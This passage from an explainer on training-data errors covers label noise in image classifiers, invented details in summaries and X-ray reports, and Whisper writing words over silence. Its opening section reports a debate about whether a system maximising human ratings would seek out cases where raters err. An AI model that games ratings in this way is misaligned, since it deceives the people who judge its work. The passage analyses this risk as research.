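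Wentworth replied that the experiment fits Yudkowsky's argument. Rolnick and colleagues had kept the correct label at least as common as any other, and accuracy plunged as soon as it was no longer the most common. Point 20 concerns cases where the label people choose most often is wrong, and the same results imply that a network will then learn the wrong label. Wentworth added that the experiment was not very relevant either way.

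Wentworth has the better argument about what the experiment tested. If a program relabels a random 40% of handwritten ones as sevens, "1" remains the most common label for every style of 1. But if 40% of people write their ones with a long upstroke, and annotators mistake all of those ones for sevens, the network can recognise the upstroke and will label them all as sevens. The experiments by Rolnick and colleagues could not have produced this second kind of error, because the noise could depend on the digit but never on the particular picture.

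Turner also objected that if only the most common label matters, accuracy should stay flat until the correct label is tied for most common. Instead, accuracy declined steadily as random noise increased, even on ImageNet, where the correct label was far ahead. Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to ignore the noise. The experiment with the averaged penalty supports that explanation, at least for MNIST, because removing chance variation eliminated the decline.

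Wentworth also pointed out that accuracy measures only a network's top answer. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network that sampled its answers in proportion to the label frequencies would be right 11% of the time.

Turner later clarified that the results show only that point 20 is not an obvious cause of catastrophe, and that labelling mistakes can and will make some things go wrong. How much goes wrong depends on how often the usual human judgement is mistaken and by how much, and an experiment with artificial noise can't measure either.

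Wentworth had discussed that question earlier with Eli Tyre in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asked why a model of human preferences that is a little off, in a predictable direction, should be catastrophic. Wentworth answered that being a little off everywhere would be fine, but ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. Wentworth's mild everyday example was a day at a theme park, where queuing took up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memories. Someone who rates such a day from memory will leave out most of the boredom, and other visitors probably will too.

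A classifier's accuracy is an average over whatever images it is given, but a system that tries to get high ratings chooses its own outputs and may find the rare situations in which ratings are most wrong. High average accuracy does little to prevent that. Tyre doubted that a system would go that far, because raters would punish blatant tricks during training and the simple lessons it learns early might stay with it. Wentworth replied that point 20 is about what happens if a system does maximise ratings. Whether training produces such a system is a separate question, which the label-noise experiments don't test.

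Davis drew on a distinction from a 2015 essay by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. One kind of system predicts which label a person would give a video, while another works out what the video shows. Both give the same labels to ordinary videos, but they may give different labels to a video that is just an offer to pay the viewer $100 for the label "apple". Davis thinks the kind of system that emerges depends on details of the training, and that arguments about perfect learners cannot settle the question.

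Another reader objected that 90% accuracy would be far too low for a powerful AI that makes a vast number of decisions. If its mistakes were independent, even a system that got 99.9% of its decisions right would have a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions. Someone replied that the mistakes might not be independent, because a system that reflects on its own goals might notice a decision that is inconsistent with all its others.

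### Errors that depend on the image

Labels produced by another model are one source of errors that depend on the particular picture. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) is an exchange about models that learn from such labels. Suppose a moderately accurate model associates green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on a green background "frog". A second model trained on its labels will learn the same association, but it can still do better than chance on correctly labelled images because many real frogs sit on green backgrounds. A systematic error can therefore reflect a real pattern in the task, which makes it harder to spot from overall accuracy.

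Wrong labels do the most damage when they are attached to the kind of image that the network will later have to classify. In a third experiment, Rolnick and colleagues took the extra, randomly labelled images from outside the dataset. When they added photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. When the extra images were random pixels, accuracy didn't fall at all, however many they added.

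Label errors in photographs collected from the web probably fall somewhere between random and systematic. A search for "ladybug" may return other insects, but also pictures that belong to none of the categories. Google's *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a way to study such errors at known rates. The researchers collected images by searching for the name of each class, and three to five people checked each of almost 213,000 images against its label. The researchers then replaced some of the clean images in two existing collections with the mismatched ones, making ten datasets with error rates from 0% to 80%. Unlike flipping labels at random, this method preserves any connection between an image's content and its wrong label.

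Dialogue systems, like image models, can be robust to ordinary label errors. Chen and Yu (2022), in *Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them*, trained dialogue systems on data with different kinds and amounts of noise and found them quite robust to the label errors that existing clean-up methods usually target.

### Tests that repeat the training errors

Rolnick and colleagues could measure what their networks had learned because their test labels were clean. Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same kinds of error. As with the thousand emails, random errors in the test labels then make a good model look bad, while a model that has learned the systematic errors looks good because the test labels contain them too.

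Heavy random noise can also hide which of two models is better. Take MNIST with 100 random labels per correct one, and suppose the test labels are just as noisy. When the network names the right digit, the test label matches it in 11 cases out of 101. When it names a wrong digit, the label matches in 10 cases out of 101. A network with a true accuracy of *A* therefore gets a measured accuracy of

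(10 + *A*)/101

That is 10.8% for the convolutional network, whose true accuracy is 91%, and 10.3% for the perceptron, whose true accuracy is 40%. The better network still scores higher on average. But MNIST has only 10,000 test images, so chance typically moves a score by about 0.3 percentage points, and the test could easily rank the two networks in the wrong order.

Suppose annotators make the systematic error of labeling every 1 with a long upstroke as a "7", and that these 1s make up 4% of all digits. A network that learns this error and reads all other digits correctly will score 100% against these labels, while a network that reads every digit correctly will score 96%.

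If the annotators mislabel only a share *r* of the upstroke ones as sevens, a network that calls them all sevens will match a share *r* of their test labels, while a network that calls them ones will match 1 − *r*. The mistaken network scores higher whenever *r* is above one half, which is also when a network starts to learn the mistake in training. So a test set labelled the same way gives misleading scores for exactly those groups of inputs where the network has learned the annotators' mistake.

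Wrong test labels can also hide an improvement. If a developer corrects the training labels but leaves the test labels as they were, the retrained network will read the upstroke ones correctly and its score will drop from 100% to 96%. The developer may conclude that the correction did harm and undo it.

Although Rolnick and colleagues are confident in noisy training data, they say that developers still need test sets checked by experts. Such a set can be small. Among 1,000 carefully checked digits, about 40 would be 1s with an upstroke, and the network would misread all of them as 7s. But the people who check the labels must not share the original annotators' habit of reading a long upstroke as the top of a 7, or the network's mistakes will count as correct answers.

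## When do loosely matched target texts teach a model to invent?

Unlike a class label, which is either right or wrong, a target text can fit its input only partly. Developers often build training sets by pairing inputs with texts that already exist, such as a news article with its opening sentence, a film's soundtrack with its subtitles, or an X-ray with the doctor's report. The writers of these texts usually knew things that the input leaves out. A model trained on such pairs may invent details and present them as if they came from the input. Most papers call this hallucination.

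### Rewording, omission and addition

Take a table that gives a person's name as Anna Berg, her birthplace as Bergen and her occupation as painter. The model has to turn it into a short biography. A target can depart from the table in three ways:

- Rewording keeps the meaning: "Bergen-born Anna Berg paints for a living."
- Omission drops content: "Anna Berg comes from Bergen."
- Addition states something the table doesn't contain: "Anna Berg (born 3 May 1961) is a painter from Bergen."

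A natural hypothesis is that target texts teach a model style when they reword the table, vagueness when they omit details from it, and invention only when they add facts to it. A model can produce a reworded or shortened target using only the table, but not a target that includes a birth date the table lacks.

The line between rewording and adding information isn't always sharp. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" looks like rewording, but it adds a breed. An addition can also be true. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes output that contradicts the input from output that the input neither supports nor contradicts, and notes that the second kind is often correct. Anna Berg may have been born on 3 May 1961, but the model has no way to check.

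### How log loss rewards an invented birth date

Suppose that none of the training tables contains a birth date, but 60% of the target biographies state one, always in brackets after the name. The model writes one token at a time, so after the name it has to predict whether a bracket comes next. As with the spam labels, log loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the frequency in its training data. That probability is 0.6 here, and the average penalty is 0.67. A model that rarely wrote the bracket, giving it a probability of 1%, would have an average penalty of 2.77.

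In every target, the opening bracket is followed by a date and never by "date unknown", so training pushes the probability of that phrase towards zero. Since the table doesn't give the date, the penalty is lowest if the model assigns each date its frequency among similar people. These frequencies are the model's prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking the particular person into account. If birthdays fall evenly over 60 years, there are about 21,900 possible dates, and the average penalty for the date is ln 21,900, or about 10. Memorising the dates in the training data could reduce that penalty, but it wouldn't help with new people.

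With sampling, 60% of new biographies will contain a birth date, and about one date in 21,900 will be right. With greedy decoding, the model opens a bracket for the date whenever that is the most probable next step. If 60% of the targets for every kind of person contain a date, every new biography will contain one. If the share is 80% for footballers and 30% for mayors, only the mayors' biographies will leave the date out. Greedy decoding also picks the most probable month, day and year, so the model will give the same birth date to people it treats as similar.

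The model can predict that a date will appear, so the date's presence is a systematic error, but the date itself is random. Random label flips did little harm to a classifier because the correct label was still the most common one. But after an open bracket, the model has no correct date to learn, and more training data only gives it a more accurate prior over dates.

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection that pairs headlines with text from the articles, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One headline gave Thursday as the day a Microsoft upgrade would be available, although the text named no day. They argue that a model that gives "Thursday" a high probability in that headline must also invent dates for other articles.

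Suppose instead that the additions have no common pattern. Sixty percent of the biographies contain one extra fact each, but these facts are split evenly among a hundred kinds, such as school prizes and lawsuits, so each kind appears in only 0.6% of the targets. At every point, a continuation that the table supports is far more probable than any one kind of extra fact, so greedy decoding leaves them all out. Sampling would still put an extra fact into about 60% of the outputs.

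Some systems use beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest total probability. In the birth-date example, if the rest of the text is equally probable in both cases, the text without a date has a probability of 0.4, while a text with any particular date has 0.6/21,900, or about 0.00003. A thorough search would leave the date out, although greedy decoding would include it. In Kang and Hashimoto's experiment, crowdworkers rated how much of the information in a generated headline appeared in the article. The same kind of model scored 3.51 with beam search and 2.96 with sampling, while human-written headlines scored 3.63.

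### News summaries and biographies

XSum is a set of 226,711 BBC articles for training and testing summarisers. The target for each article is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote, and the input is the rest of the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested four summarisers trained on this data. For 500 articles, three annotators checked each model's summary and the journalist's sentence against the article. For each type of error, the table shows the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one of the same words.

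| Writer of the summary | Adds unsupported content | Misstates the article's content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 73.1% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| The four models | 63.3–71.5% | 16.9–19.9% | 73.1–79.3% |

The models added content about as often as the journalists did. The journalists knew the story, and Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but more than 90% of the models' additions were false.

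One article reported that Zac Goldsmith would be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model summarised it with a sentence about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The surname comes from the article, but "Nigel" probably comes from the prior, since UKIP's best-known leader was Nigel Farage. A prior can also supply correct details, as when another model, which had been trained on a lot of other text before it learned to summarise, added that the election was in 2016.

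Comparing datasets doesn't easily show whether rewording or added content in the target texts teaches a model to invent. *FEQA* (2020) reports that models trained on CNN/DM, a news dataset, copied most of their summaries' wording from the source and were more faithful to it than models trained on XSum. XSum's reference summaries reword the source much more heavily, but they also add a lot of content, so either could explain the difference.

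Additions are common in biographies too. WikiBio pairs fact tables from Wikipedia with the opening sentences of the same articles. For *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019), three people checked each of 1,100 targets against its table, and 62% of the targets contained additions. One target, for example, named a drummer's band, which the table did not include.

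The models trained on WikiBio seem to have added less information than their target texts did. When crowdworkers compared pairs of texts and counted any extra information as a fault, they preferred the best models' biographies to the real ones. This may be partly because the real biographies also left out useful facts from the tables. But the result fits the theory, because a band's name is a much less regular addition than a birth date. Dhingra and colleagues thought a model was highly unlikely to produce that band's name without seeing it in the table.

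Loose targets also distort evaluation. Developers often score a generated text with BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases it shares with a target. Dhingra and colleagues wrote two biographies of the drummer. One falsely placed him in the Grateful Dead and scored 0.79 on BLEU. The other correctly said that he came from Seattle and scored 0.73. The false version scored higher because it repeated the target's phrase about playing in a band. Among 13 versions of one model, those with higher ROUGE scores tended to get lower human ratings (a correlation of −0.59), so a developer who chose by ROUGE would tend to pick a worse version.

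Some researchers have since stopped assuming that the target summary is perfect. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several teams that instead asked people to check summaries against the source.

### A test that separates omission from addition

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, came close to testing the kinds of looseness separately. They used a dataset that pairs lists of a restaurant's attributes, such as its price range and location, with descriptions by crowdworkers, who had often left attributes out or added new ones. The team used a script to correct the lists and left the descriptions unchanged. If a description didn't mention the price, the script removed the price from the list, and if it mentioned an unlisted location, the script added that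 location.

They trained the same model on four versions of the data: the original, one with only the omissions corrected, one with only the additions corrected, and one with both corrected. The table shows the model's errors on corrected test data, as percentages of all attributes.

| Training data | Attributes left out | Attributes invented |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.81% | 0.34% |
| Omissions corrected | 2.84% | 0.43% |
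| Additions corrected | 11.58% | 0.02% |
| Both corrected | 1.31% | 0.17% |

Correcting the omissions in the target texts mainly reduced the model's omissions, and correcting the additions mainly reduced its inventions. This supports the hypothesis, except that omissions taught the model to leave facts out rather than state them vaguely. The experiment also suggests that rewording is fairly harmless, since the crowdworkers' varied phrasing remained after both corrections and the model still got fewer than 2% of the attributes wrong.

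Inventions were rare even with the original training data, perhaps because there were only eight possible attributes. Many lists in the original test set already contained all eight, which left nothing to invent, and the same model's invention rate there was only 0.06%. Dušek and colleagues therefore stress omissions, which were far more common.

Translation data offers a less direct test. In *Beyond Noise*, Briakou and Carpuat (2021) started with closely matched French and English sentence pairs and damaged a growing share of them. They replaced words with more general or more specific ones, swapped phrases for unrelated ones, or deleted phrases. They measured translation quality with BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100.

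With 20% of the pairs damaged, no kind of damage lowered the French-to-English score by more than about 0.4 BLEU points. With 50% damaged, replacing words lowered it by 5.9 points, deletions by 1.9 and swapped phrases by 0.5. These categories don't match the three kinds of looseness, because a more specific word adds information, and deleting a phrase from the source sentence turns its translation into an addition. BLEU also doesn't count inventions. But the experiment does show that small mismatches can do little harm until they become frequent.

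### How decoding can amplify a pattern

Invented content can also be more common in a model's replies than in its training data. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues studied three datasets of conversations in which one person has a short passage of facts to draw on. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the best known of the three, two linguists found content that the passage didn't support in 62% of 200 replies. The team then trained three models on each dataset. The table shows the share of replies with unsupported content.

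| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

Much of the unsupported content in the human replies consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences. A person may write truthfully about a favourite holiday, but a model that learns to write about one has to invent it.

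Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes for the increase, including how the models' output was sampled, but did not test them separately. At each step, the models sampled from only the most probable tokens, using just enough of them to reach 60% of the total probability. Suppose a reply can begin in two ways, and the unsupported one has a probability of 62%. The model then uses it every time, because it alone exceeds the 60% cutoff. Real replies involve many more choices, but the example shows how decoding can make unsupported replies more common than they are in the training data, even if the model's probabilities match that data exactly.

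CTRL, the exception on Wizard of Wikipedia, was a version of GPT-2 with extra signals that steered it towards supported statements. However, 42% of its replies on that dataset were supported but didn't fit the conversation, mostly because the model had copied large parts of the passage.

Amplification is even clearer in translation. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English models on a clean dataset plus different amounts of bad data. With clean data alone, the BLEU score was 27.2. They made one kind of bad data by shuffling the English sentences, so that each German sentence had an unrelated translation. Adding as many shuffled pairs as clean ones lowered the score by only 1.9 points. For another kind, they used the German sentence itself as the target. Adding copies equal to just 5% of the clean data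 lowered the score to 17.6, and adding as many copies as clean pairs lowered it to 3.2.

The shuffled English sentences are entirely unsupported by the German input, but the input doesn't predict them either, so they mostly teach the model what English sentences look like. Copied sentences, by contrast, follow a perfectly regular rule. When the team added copies equal to 20% of the original data, the copies made up only one-sixth of the training pairs, yet 60% of the model's translations were exact copies of the German. Regularity alone doesn't explain this, because a model that followed the majority of its training pairs would have produced English.

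Beam search probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the model starts copying with a probability of 0.17. Each later word is then almost certain, so the complete copy also has a probability of about 0.17. A translation can be worded in many good ways, so each word is less certain. If the best choice has a probability of 0.8 at each of ten words, the best translation has a total probability of 0.83 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.09. Beam search therefore favours the copy, even though five in six training targets were English. Khayrallah and Koehn cite experiments by Ott and colleagues in which searching more widely made models copy even more. Because beam search favours text with few uncertain choices, it can promote a regular mistake such as copying, even while it suppresses an invented detail such as a birth date.

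### X-ray reports that mention missing scans

Reports on chest X-rays closely resemble the birth-date example. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, but many models receive only the new image. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 reports, for 18 keywords such as "unchanged" and "previous". About 76% of the reports contained at least one. Some of the matches were not comparisons. For example, "emphysematous changes" describes the current state of the lungs.

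Models trained on such reports also write that a patient's heart is "stable" or "unchanged". *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of its model's output referred to earlier reports, which the model had never received. When the researchers deleted sentences with such references from the targets and retrained the model, the references fell by 99.8% and a measure of clinical accuracy fell by 4.0%. Since only the targets changed, this is strong evidence that they had caused almost all of the invented references.

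The radiologists had not made a mistake, and their comparisons were unsupported only because the model lacked the earlier scans. Hiding part of the input created a mistake here, whereas hiding the sender's address in the example of the mislabelled mailing list could stop a filter from learning one.

Even a correct guess about what has changed since a prior exam is not much use. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, point out that "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell a doctor whether the heart is enlarged.

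### Removing or ignoring unsupported content

The simplest repair is to filter out examples with unsupported targets. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) tested this on summaries of *New York Times* articles. A model trained on all the data invented a person's name in 18.05% of its summaries. A name-recognition program found about 23,000 training summaries that named a person missing from the article. When these examples were removed, the rate fell to 7.14%.

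They also developed a method that doesn't need a rule for each kind of error. They corrected 20 summaries that contained invented names by hand, then briefly trained one copy of the model on the wrong versions and another on the corrected ones. If a training example became harder to predict for the copy trained on the corrected versions than for the other, it had probably encouraged the error. Removing the 50,000 most suspicious examples reduced the rate to 5.24%, but the model's summaries matched the target summaries slightly less well.

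Ladhak and colleagues also tested the method on errors they had planted. In a copy of XSum, they took the examples where both the article and the summary mentioned England, and changed "England" to "China" in about half of those summaries. The changed examples made up 1.2% of the data, but the model learned to make the same swap.

Filtering discards the good parts of an example along with the bad. A developer can instead mask the unsupported words, which means leaving them out of the penalty. The mask would have to cover both the birth date and the bracket before it, or the model would still learn to open a bracket 60% of the time.

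Ramesh and colleagues deleted references to earlier scans from the targets. They edited 103 reports by hand, used most of them to train a program that marks such references, and ran it on the whole collection. A system that assembles reports from existing ones then scored slightly better against targets that medical experts had edited. The deletions sometimes left broken sentences, such as "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure vascular cephalization."

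Briakou and Carpuat kept the mismatched words but tagged them, so their translation model could learn the difference between matching and mismatched text. When the model translated new sentences, they tagged every word as matching. This recovered some of the lost quality, even though the tags were often wrong. But a model trained only on closely matching pairs did at least as well.

Loss truncation finds errors without a separate program, because unpredictable additions have a high loss. In the Gigaword sample, the average log loss was 34.3 for headlines that needed new facts and 20.5 for the others. Kang and Hashimoto first trained their model on all the examples to learn to write fluent headlines, then continued training without the 60% that had the highest loss. They also generated many headlines and kept only the most probable tenth. These scored 3.79 for factuality, higher than headlines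 from beam search with ordinary training and slightly higher than the human headlines. The scores don't separate the effect of the training from that of the selection.

Loss truncation should work best on details with many possible values, because it is less likely to remove predictable additions. A birth date adds about 10 to the penalty, but a random day of the week adds only about 2 (ln 7), and "unchanged" in an X-ray report may add almost nothing.

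Another approach is to train the model to prefer a corrected version of a text to the original. Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 remove references to earlier scans from nearly 20,000 reports, for instance by changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". A model trained to prefer the edited reports produced 3.2 to 4.8 times fewer lines that referred to earlier scans, with little effect on clinical accuracy. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references, so even imperfect corrections can help if they consistently reduce the same error.

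The good and bad versions of a summary should differ in little except the error. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, made bad summaries by inserting false names and unsupported statements into good ones. When they altered few sentences, the faithfulness score of a small model rose from 0.73 to 0.77. When they altered at least half of the sentences, it fell to 0.71. They warn that if the versions differ in other ways, a model may learn to prefer the style of the good summaries instead of their accuracy.

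### Invention from well-matched targets

Models trained on well-matched targets also invent, so loose targets are not the only cause. After Ladhak and colleagues removed every training summary in which their program found an unsupported person, the model still invented names in 7% of its summaries. The program may have missed some bad examples, but that is unlikely to explain all the invented names, because invention also depends on the model itself.

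In the XSum study, models misstated the content of articles more than twice as often as journalists did, so they can't simply have copied the journalists' error rate. Maynez and colleagues also compared two models that had the same basic design and trained on the same summaries, but one had first learned from a large amount of other text. The article fully supported 26.9% of that model's summaries, compared with 20.7% of the other's. Dušek and colleagues found that training on clean restaurant data barely helped a weaker model, whose total error rate fell from 35.0% to 31.9%.

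Loose targets are therefore one cause of invention among several, such as poor reading of the input, a strong prior from earlier training and, possibly, training on true facts that the model doesn't know. But loose targets can still cause invention even when other causes exist. In the X-ray experiment, changing the targets alone removed almost all references to missing scans.

Summarisers have improved since these early studies. In 2022, Li and colleagues put the share of unfaithful summaries from the best models of the time at about 30%. Lakara and colleagues tested four small models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family without any extra training for the task. The faithfulness score was 0.72 for the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.95 for the largest, with 7 billion. Training on good and bad summaries raised the smallest model's score by 0.05 and the largest's by only 0.01. These scores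 are not directly comparable with the 30% figure, but the trend suggests that today's much larger models do better still on ordinary summaries. Even so, a more capable model would still learn to invent birth dates if it trained on biographies like those in the example, because the tables don't contain those dates.

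## Why do speech recognisers write words that nobody said?

Captions on web videos are loosely matched targets too. People write them for viewers, so they may shorten what a speaker says, appear a second late, or contain text that nobody speaks, such as the name of the subtitling company. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from such captions. It transcribes speech very well, but it often writes sentences when the audio is silence or music.

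### What Whisper learned from captions

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet. OpenAI cut the audio into 30-second segments and trained Whisper to predict each segment's transcript. Whisper's encoder turns the sound into numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model does.

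The Whisper team used programs to discard transcripts that another speech recogniser had probably produced, such as those entirely in capitals. After training a first model, the team inspected large sources with high error rates and found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. They dropped the worst sources, but 680,000 hours was too much to check line by line. They also kept some segments without speech and labelled them with a special "no speech" marker, so that Whisper had some examples of the right response to silence.

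Early versions of Whisper tended to insert a name for the speaker, which was almost always wrong. Many training transcripts name the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who it is, just as the tables in the earlier example did not reveal a birth date. The team briefly fine-tuned the models on transcripts without speaker names, and the models stopped inserting them.

Subtitle credits are easier to learn than names because their wording hardly changes. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, cites a case of Whisper reliably writing "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("subtitles by SWISS TXT") over the title music of Swiss broadcasts. Nobody says that line, but it appears in subtitle files. If title music usually comes with the same credit, log loss rewards a model for writing the credit whenever such music plays. The evidence is circumstantial, since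 OpenAI has not published the captions.

### Experiments with deliberately mismatched transcripts

Frieske and Shi (2024) tested the effect of wrong transcripts directly in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*. They took about 104,000 audiobook recordings with correct transcripts, added 10,000 mismatched pairs of recordings and transcripts of different kinds, and trained the same type of recogniser on each version. The table shows the word error rate averaged over four test sets. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken.

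| Mismatched pairs added | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Repeated recordings, each time with a different transcript | 12.2% |
| Different recordings with different transcripts | 13.9% |
| Ten pairs, repeated many times | 15.4% |
| Different recordings with repeated transcripts | 27.4% |

Attaching the same transcripts to many different recordings did by far the most damage, and most of the resulting model's errors were copies of those transcripts. Subtitle credits follow the same pattern, with one line of text attached to many pieces of music. As with the copied sentences in machine translation, a fixed text probably needs only a modest probability to outrank every other output on a difficult recording.

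Mismatched transcripts that occurred only once raised the error rate by just 2.5 points. But when Frieske and Shi added a second of noise to the start of the test recordings, the model trained on these transcripts invented text more often than the other models did, and most of what it invented was not copied from its training text. This result is less certain because Frieske and Shi used automatic thresholds to identify inventions. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, later tried those thresholds on other recognisers' output and found no agreement with human judgements.

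### How often Whisper writes over silence

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured how often Whisper large-v3 writes words when nobody is speaking. The test used 1,810 clips without speech: 42 of room tone (the faint background noise of a quiet room), 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds. The correct transcript of every clip is empty, but Whisper wrote words on 61.9% of the room-tone clips, 97.0% of the music and 89.9% of the other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three rates are 100%. The music figure may be too high, since some tracks may contain singing, and the room-tone figure is imprecise because it comes from only 42 clips.

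Hallucination rates vary a lot with the sounds tested and the definition of an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for only 40.3% of the non-speech clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025).

The invented text is repetitive. Zolkepli merged four public lists into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Most are fragments that appeared only once, but 3,882 appeared at least twice, and half of those are one or two words long. Familiar examples are "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". On 4,421 real recordings in which a program detected no voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in the lexicon. On recordings from the same source that contained speech, the share was about a fifth.

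Zolkepli's benchmark also includes ordinary speech, speech with background noise, and 6,267 clips in which a synthetic voice says one of the stock phrases. These are necessary because a model that never wrote anything would get a perfect score on silence.

### Invented sentences in real interviews

Whisper also adds sentences when it transcribes recordings of people talking. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through it in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the transcripts.

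Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the inventions as harmful. Some described violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some sounded like a broadcaster or referred the reader to a website. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Another broke off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Inventions were more common for people who spoke with longer pauses, as people with aphasia often do.

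The team transcribed each recording twice and looked for passages that differed, since invented text often changes from one run to the next. This check would miss an invented stock phrase that came out the same both times, so the true rate of invention may be higher.

### Why filtering can leave the habit in place

Text that Whisper invents can affect other models, because developers often train new recognisers on its transcripts. Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster version, learned this way, and so did models trained on Granary, NVIDIA's speech collection in 25 European languages. Developers usually try to delete the invented text before training. *MOSEL* (2024), another large European speech collection, flags it so that users can leave it out.

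Zolkepli argues that deleting wrongly transcribed clips hides the problem without fixing it. Suppose Whisper transcribes a clip of closing music as "thank you for watching", and a filter deletes the clip. The student has one fewer wrong example, but still no example of closing music with an empty transcript. If the filter removes nearly every clip without speech, nothing in the training data shows that an empty transcript is ever correct. When the student later receives music, it can only fall back on its prior and write something common in transcripts. Keeping the clip with an empty transcript would avoid this. Filtering worked better for the news summaries with invented names because plenty of similar articles with accurate summaries remained.

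Cutting recordings down to the parts with speech has the same effect. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 wrote words when no voice was present or got stuck repeating itself. This happened on 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube audio. The rate was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but contains only segments with speech.

Zolkepli inferred the effect on students from how developers build such datasets, and did not compare a student trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. Comparisons of existing models give mixed results. Atwany and colleagues used a language model to identify inventions in transcripts of 13 sets of speech recordings. The large version of Distil-Whisper invented less often than its teacher on six sets, more often on six, and equally often on one. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that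 Distil-Whisper invents less than Whisper on long recordings. These results do not establish how a student trained on filtered data behaves on silence.

### Teaching the difference between silence and speech

The obvious remedy is to train on clips of silence and noise paired with empty transcripts. The developer Mesolitica included such clips when it fine-tuned Whisper's "turbo" version for Malay. The table shows Zolkepli's measurements before and after fine-tuning.

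| | Turbo | Mesolitica's version |
|---|---|---|
| Writes words over room tone | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Writes words over music | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Writes words over other sounds | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Recovers stock phrases when a voice says them | 68.0% | 41.1% |

Mesolitica's version also wrote nothing for 58.0% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. Zolkepli concludes that it learned to write less in general rather than to detect silence. But specialising in Malay may explain part of the loss, because the stock phrases come from 83 languages.

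A model can make "thank you for watching" less likely over music by lowering the phrase's probability everywhere, or only when nobody is speaking. Both changes reduce the penalty on clips of music equally. But if the training data also contains clips in which someone says the phrase, lowering its probability everywhere increases the penalty on those clips.

Whisper already has much of the information it needs to tell the two situations apart. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that the encoder's internal numbers help predict whether Whisper will invent text. Adjusting those numbers cut the share of non-speech clips for which large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech.

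To teach the difference, Zolkepli generated 22,845 training clips of synthetic voices saying the stock phrases. Zolkepli then fine-tuned large-v3 twice with each of 33 settings, once with these clips and once without. Both training sets included silence, music, noise and ordinary speech. In 31 of the 33 pairs, the model trained with the clips invented less text on the 4,421 voice-free recordings, and in 32 it was better at transcribing the phrases when they were spoken. The table shows a typical pair and the pair with the model Zolkepli considers best.

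| Model | Writes words on voice-free recordings | Recovers spoken phrases | English word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Typical setting, no spoken phrases | 92.5% | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| Typical setting, with spoken phrases | 80.7% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Best model's setting, no spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
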